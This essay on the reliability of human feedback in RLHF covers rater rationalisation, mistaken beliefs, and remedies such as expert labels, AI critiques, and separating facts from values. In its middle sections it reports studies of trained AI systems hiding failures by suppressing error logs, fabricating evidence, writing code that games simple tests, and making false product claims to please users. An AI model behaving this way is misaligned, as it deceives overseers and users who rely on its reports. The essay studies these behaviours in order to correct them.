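A rater may accept a reason for her choice that is not why she made it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice on the next page. On 200 trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. The participants did not notice the swap on 91% of these trials. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate".

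The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but not that they usually invent reasons for the choices they did make. The justification page showed only one answer, so some people may have forgotten which answer they had picked and described the text in front of them. Some justifications matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

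People explain their choices least reliably when they don't notice what influenced them. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position. A rater who chooses an answer because it comes first will probably give some other reason, and that reason may still seem sensible to her a month later. Randomizing the order of the answers reveals such defaults better than asking raters about them.

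### Asking what a rater believes

Raters have less room to invent an answer if the developer asks what they think A says and what would happen to someone who followed it, rather than why they chose it. The economist Charles Manski made the general case for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). Many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices, so he urged researchers to ask people for their expectations, as probabilities, and to analyse these together with the choices. Separate questions about facts and values may also help raters, since *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research in which confusing scientific facts with personal values was one source of disagreement.

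Suppose a rater picks the decisive tax answer A whenever she thinks the risk of a penalty is below a limit that reflects her values. If she values a decisive answer at 3 and a penalty at −10, her limit is 30%. Suppose also that the true risk is 50%.

| Risk she states | Her choice | Her limit | Her choice if she knew the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | Above 5% | Unknown |
| 60% | A | Above 60% | A |
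| 40% | B | Below 40% | B |
| 60% | B | Below 60% | Unknown |

The first two raters give the same label, but only the second has shown that she would accept the real risk. To learn more about the first, the developer can give her other pairs that trade decisiveness against risk. If she picks the decisive answer whenever she estimates the risk at 25% or less, and the cautious one whenever she estimates it at 35% or more, her limit is about 30%. With that limit, she would have chosen B had she known the true risk was 50%, so her original label came from a misunderstanding. This assumes that her limit stays the same across pairs.

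The developer needs to know the true risk to call a belief mistaken, but can identify a value difference without knowing it. If two raters state the same beliefs about everything that matters to them and still choose differently, their values differ.

Stated beliefs can be rationalizations too. A rater who has just chosen A may justify her choice by saying the risk is low. Asking before she chooses avoids this, but it draws her attention to penalties she might have ignored. The developer can ask half the raters before the choice and half after it, and see whether the two groups differ in their choices or stated risks.

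Payment can encourage honest answers when someone can check the facts. For example, the developer could ask for the probability that the law forbids the deduction, and pay $1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the law forbids it, 0 if it doesn't). A rater who believes the probability is 30% expects to earn $0.79 by saying so, but only about $0.73 by saying 5%. The developer can't pay this way for a question like whether an answer is respectful, because no specialist can settle it without making a value judgement.

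## Non-expert raters on hard tasks

In the tax example, at least 40 of every 100 raters could see the error. On harder work, such as long programs or medical and legal advice, few raters may be able to check the answers. Suppose answer A gets a rule about foreign pensions wrong, and only 2 raters in 100 know the rule. The other 98 choose A because it sounds more confident.

### Agreement without understanding

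A Bradley–Terry fit to this 98–2 split puts A ahead by 3.89. Two raters disagree only 4% of the time. If every rater repeats her choice when asked again, persistent disagreement (τ) is 0.08, low enough that a developer would probably average over the labels. Filtering out inconsistent raters would remove nobody, and a reliability model that allows negative scores would assign them to the two raters who know the rule.

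Ninety-eight people who saw the error and didn't mind it would produce the same figures. Methods that rely on disagreement or self-contradiction therefore miss a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Detecting such a mistake requires information from outside the labels, such as a note explaining the rule or a specialist's check.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case of this kind, in which evaluators judged videos of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. More evaluators watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake.

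### How many labels a hidden difference needs

Even without a shared mistake, a difference that raters can barely see takes many labels to detect. Xing's minimum for finding the better of two answers has a simple form. If there is no default, one answer is better by δ (delta) and the risk of picking the wrong one must be at most ε (epsilon), the number of labels n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2ε)² / (β²δ²)

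To meet this standard, a test must pick A with probability at least 1 − ε when A is better and at most ε when B is better. The labels in the two cases must therefore differ enough to allow a gap of 1 − 2ε. Each label adds at most (βδ)²/2 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cases, so a small β requires a large n.

With a value gap of 1 and a 5% risk of error, the top of the fraction is 3.24:

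| Attention multiplier β | Xing's minimum | Labels a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 81 | About 270 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A slightly tighter version of the formula raises the minimums to 3.5 and 81.3 labels, which round up to 4 and 82. The last column shows that a simple majority vote needs about three times as many, so these minimums are optimistic. At β = 0, the labels carry no information about which answer is better.

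When β falls to a fifth of its value, the minimum number of labels rises 25-fold, so a developer could pay up to about 25 times as much per label for a change that raises β from 0.2 back to 1. Xing concludes that help for raters is valuable insofar as it raises β on the comparisons that matter, and that choosing pairs more cleverly can't replace raters' attention.

A default can make a developer surer of the wrong answer as labels accumulate. Suppose B is better by 1, β is 0.2 and A's confident tone adds a default of 0.6 in A's favor. The log odds of choosing A are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so raters choose A 60% of the time. A wins the majority in 75% of samples of 11 labels, 98% of samples of 101 and almost every sample of 1,001. If β rose to 1, the log odds would be 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the majority would choose B with the same default.

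### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes raters can't check the work because they don't see all of it. An AI agent may run dozens of commands while the rater reads only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who forms a belief about what the system did and judges it by the value she expects, given that belief. Standard training treats her choices as judgements of what happened. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what she sees, this training favours whatever behaviour looks best to her.

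In their main example, a system installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and then tries to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, by an amount r.

Suppose r is 5. A visible failure is then worth 1 − 5 = −4, and a hidden one −9. A rater who sees only the driver's success message doesn't know whether the system stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. She therefore prefers it to the log with the visible failure by 2, although hiding the failure is actually worse by 5, and training rewards hiding it. This happens whenever the probability she assigns to a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r),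 which is 50% here.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the system scores better with raters partly because they overestimate it more. Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem, "overjustification". For example, a system can install a package silently or print a long log that the user doesn't want. If raters doubt that silent installations happened, training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues proved that when training settles on behaviour that is not the best, and the best behaviour does not look best to raters, the result must show at least one of these faults.

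A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs, but not always completely. In the driver example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was suppressing errors. The developer therefore can't tell from the labels how the rater values each outcome, and some reward functions that fit her choices still favour hiding errors. In the example with the long log, her choices and beliefs are enough to recover her values. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard training led to the wrong behaviour. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account led to the correct behaviour in three of them, though one of those was by luck, according to the paper.

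The theory requires only one rater with fixed values who chooses sensibly given her beliefs. Other raters with the same values and beliefs would tend to make the same choices, so adding them would strengthen the incentive to hide failures.

### Recovering values from mistaken beliefs

Raters don't form beliefs about every step a computer took, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. In their model, a rater's judgement is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she values it. The true value to her is the same weighted sum over the features that are actually present.

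Suppose a rater values a working program at 4 and a security hole at −6. If she overlooks a hole in a working program, she rates it 4, although it is worth −2 to her. If she overlooks every hole, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, and a rater who liked security holes but also overlooked them all could give the same ratings.

Now suppose she notices a hole in another working program and rates that program −2. The developer knows that she values a working program at 4, so she must value the hole at −6. The developer can then correct her first rating from 4 to −2, even though she never found the hole in that program. Developers can therefore learn more from a few ratings where raters notice the problem than from many where they miss it.

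The correction works only if the developer knows which holes exist and which ones the rater noticed. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the true values if every combination of features that actually occurs can be built by adding and subtracting combinations that raters believed they saw. The developer has to learn what raters believed from a source other than the ratings, for instance by asking them which flaws they found.

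Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features. A richer list works if it can express both her values and her beliefs, although it may leave more possibilities open. They suggest that future experiments take such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but it is uncertain whether those representations would capture what a hurried rater believes and not only what is true.

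### Beliefs about what the system can do

Raters can also understand everything they are shown and still misjudge what the system they are training can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an action partly by how well they expect the trained system to carry it out. For example, a rater might prefer a quick route along a cliff edge if they expect the car to steer perfectly, but a longer route if they don't.

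They tested this with clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. They collected data from 259 people and used 46 from each group in the final analysis.

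People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

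The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and quality checks had removed 113 people, so the effect may not be the same size in ordinary labelling. It is also unclear whether the video changed only people's beliefs about the car. Those who watched the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, which fits a change in beliefs, but the crash may also have reminded them how much they care about safety and led them to give it more weight.

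Whether a rater's wrong belief about how well the car can learn counts as a misunderstanding depends on the instructions. The belief matters if raters are told to choose the clip the car should learn from, but not if they are told to choose the clip that shows better driving. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car, which suggests that they should choose the clip to learn from but does not say so.

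Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the effect on training, using an agent that crossed a grid with dangerous squares and sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, training on preferences based on perfect control led to an average score of −8.45, against −7.36 for preferences based on the right amount of error. With 10% random moves, however, assuming perfect control gave the better result, 3.11 against 1.47. They suggest telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how it currently behaves.

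### What training does with such labels

Training on labels that reward a convincing manner can make a system more convincing. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. They rewarded programs for passing two very simple tests, because people checking code also tended to rely on simple tests.

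People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training. Thirty-five recruits had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

| | Increase in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
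| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model selected misleading evidence or made evidence up. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to try.

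In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the set-up probably caused much of this. During training, the reward models for the questions never saw the story. The question-answering model saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. They reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

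The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. It is uncertain, though, whether ordinary training would produce such models. A reward model without access to the story has, in effect, a β of zero for correctness and can reward only how an answer sounds. The original experiment is therefore good evidence about judges who can't check anything, but only weak evidence about those who can check a little.

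A later experiment supports the same concern without depending on those reward models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that advised users about a product feature, such as 5G support on a phone. The users could see only the price. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before being trained for immediate user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

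The model's internal probability estimates shifted much less than its statements, so the training seems to have changed its reports more than its underlying assessments. A language model classified the statements, but occasional misclassification can't explain increases this large. A model's statements can change this much when its reward depends on the approval of people who can't check them.

How much drift a biased reward causes depends on how hard the developer trains against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), where k is the training pressure, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all answers of one kind score higher than the rest by the same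 gap, then

new odds of that kind = old odds × e^(k × gap)

The same formula applies to confident but wrong tax answers. A 60–40 split gives them a lead of 0.405, and e^0.405 is 1.5. Suppose the model originally gives such answers 20% of the time:

| Training pressure k | Share of confident, wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A trained system can therefore almost always give the kind of answer that only a small majority of raters preferred. The same happens if the developer doesn't train the model further but generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With ten answers, there is an 89% chance that at least one is confident and wrong, and the developer would keep such an answer.

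In practice, reward scores vary both among answers that agree with a user's false belief and among answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues proved that light training increases sycophancy if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. The effect is small when the original model hardly ever agrees with the false belief. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

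They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply it where it is needed, a developer has to know when the user's belief is false, and non-expert labels don't reveal this. The penalty would also be wrong for matters of taste, where the user may want agreement.

### Replacing raters with experts

One remedy is to hire experts who can check the answers. If experts have a β of 1 and other raters a β of 0.2, one expert label is worth about 25 ordinary ones, so hiring experts could save money even if they charge much more. However, their labels will reflect their values as well as their knowledge.

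Suppose again that 60% of ordinary raters and 5% of accountants choose the confident tax answer. If 25% of ordinary raters still choose it after reading a note about the error, misunderstanding accounts for 35 points of the 55-point gap, and the remaining 20 may be a value difference. Training on the accountants' labels would correct 35 of every 100 ordinary raters' choices, but it would also override 20 that they would still make after reading the note.

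The same three measurements would work in medicine or law. Doctors may worry more than patients about a rare side effect, and lawyers may prefer a cautious letter when a client wants a quick settlement. If patients who have read the relevant facts choose as doctors do, the doctors' labels are a good substitute for theirs. If patients who understood the facts still choose differently from doctors, the gap is probably a value difference.

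Wen and colleagues' experiment lets us compare careful and hurried judgements on the same material. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers to the story questions. Raters with three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the model's answers even before training, when guessing would have got about half wrong. This comparison measures the effect of time more than expertise, but the programming results suggest that expertise alone isn't enough. The students knew the programming language and could run the code, yet they misjudged 31% of programs before training and 46% after.

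Developers who use experts also need to check how often they agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which is about testing the safety of mental-health AI, cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on rater agreement in their method sections. The labels were assumed to be reliable enough. Developers should measure experts' agreement on the facts separately from their agreement on which answer is better. If two psychiatrists agree about the risk in a reply but prefer different replies, a third psychiatrist's vote won't show what patients want.

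Planted errors can show whether experts are an improvement over other raters. If accountants working at the normal pace find no more of the errors than other raters do, paying extra for them has not raised β. If they find nearly all of the errors but still choose differently from well-informed users, their labels accurately reflect their own values rather than the users'.

### Giving raters AI assistance

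An AI system could instead help ordinary raters check the answers, for instance by writing a critique of each one. In the example where B is better by 1, a critique that raised β from 0.2 to 1 would turn a 60–40 majority for A into a 60–40 majority for B. But a critique can act as a default. Suppose it misses the error in A and describes B at length as indecisive, adding 0.8 to the pull towards A. The log odds are then 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, and A wins 60–40 again, although raters are now fully weighing the difference in value.

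The best evidence that assistance helps raters comes from showing them the consequences of advice. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators gave feedback after seeing a simulation of what would happen if the user followed the advice. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on this feedback made systems significantly more useful than training on immediate reactions, while users remained highly satisfied. With this method, a rater comparing the tax answers would see the bill and the penalty before choosing.

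This supports giving raters information they lack, but it is only indirect evidence for giving them critiques, because critiques argue a case as well as supply facts. Simulated consequences can also be wrong. If the simulation overlooks the penalty, every rater who relies on it will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like a success. *RLHS* warns that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.

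A developer shouldn't judge assistance by how many errors raters report. Suppose raters without help flag 40% of answers with a planted error and 10% of sound answers. With critiques, they flag more of both:

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Critique that mostly causes suspicion | 70% | 35% | 0.91 |
| Critique that helps raters see errors | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |

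With either critique, raters find 70 of every 100 errors instead of 40, but only one critique makes them better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. The test should also include deliberately wrong critiques. If raters follow a false criticism as readily as a true one, they are trusting the assistant instead of checking the answer.

The assistant also needs testing on errors that arise naturally. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that had scored 99.3% at distinguishing deliberately flawed programs in earlier work, on a scale where chance is 50%. On the misleading answers that their own training produced, it did no better than chance. An assistant trained to win raters' approval could have another weakness, because a persuasive critique may earn as much approval as an accurate one.

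### Separating facts from trade-offs

A developer can use experts' knowledge without using their preferences. For example, the developer could ask tax specialists how likely the confident answer is to lead to a penalty, and ask users how they would weigh that risk against a decisive answer. This follows the structure of Lang and Forré's model, which separates the features of an answer from the value a person puts on them.

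Suppose 100 users all value a decisive answer at 3 and the cautious answer B at 0. Of these users, 75 value a penalty at −10 and the other 25 value it at −4. Thirty-five of the 75 have missed the error and think the risk of a penalty is 5%, while everyone else knows it is 50%.

| Users | Value of A at the risk they believe | Choice | Value of A at the true risk | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
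| 35 who missed the error | 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 | A | 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 | B |
| 40 who saw it and mind penalties a lot | 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 | B | −2 | B |
| 25 who saw it and mind penalties less | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | A | 1 | A |

The original labels split 60–40 for A. Combining the specialists' estimate of the risk with the users' own weights changes the split to 25–75. This corrects the 35 mistakes and keeps the value difference between the other two groups, which labels from specialists alone might have erased. The method would work even if all 100 users had missed the error, because it doesn't rely on them to find it.

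The support for this remedy is theoretical, since Lang and Forré's work contains no experiment. Their model also assumes that people add up the value of each feature separately. A user might tolerate a risky answer or a rude one, but not an answer that is both. The list of features may also be incomplete. If users like the confident answer because it is easy to explain to a spouse, questions about risk and decisiveness won't capture that reason.

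The division of labour can also fail if specialists' values influence their risk estimates. To check for this, the developer can have specialists estimate the risk and then state their own preferences. If those who prefer cautious answers consistently give higher estimates for the same cases, their values may be affecting estimates that the developer treats as facts.

To test the whole method, a developer could use the specialists' facts and the users' stated weights to predict which answer users will choose in new pairs. A separate random group of users would read the same facts and choose. If the method predicts that 25% will choose A and 27% do, it has probably captured most of what matters to them. If 45% choose A, either the questions left out something users care about or the users did not understand the facts. A short quiz on the facts would help show which.
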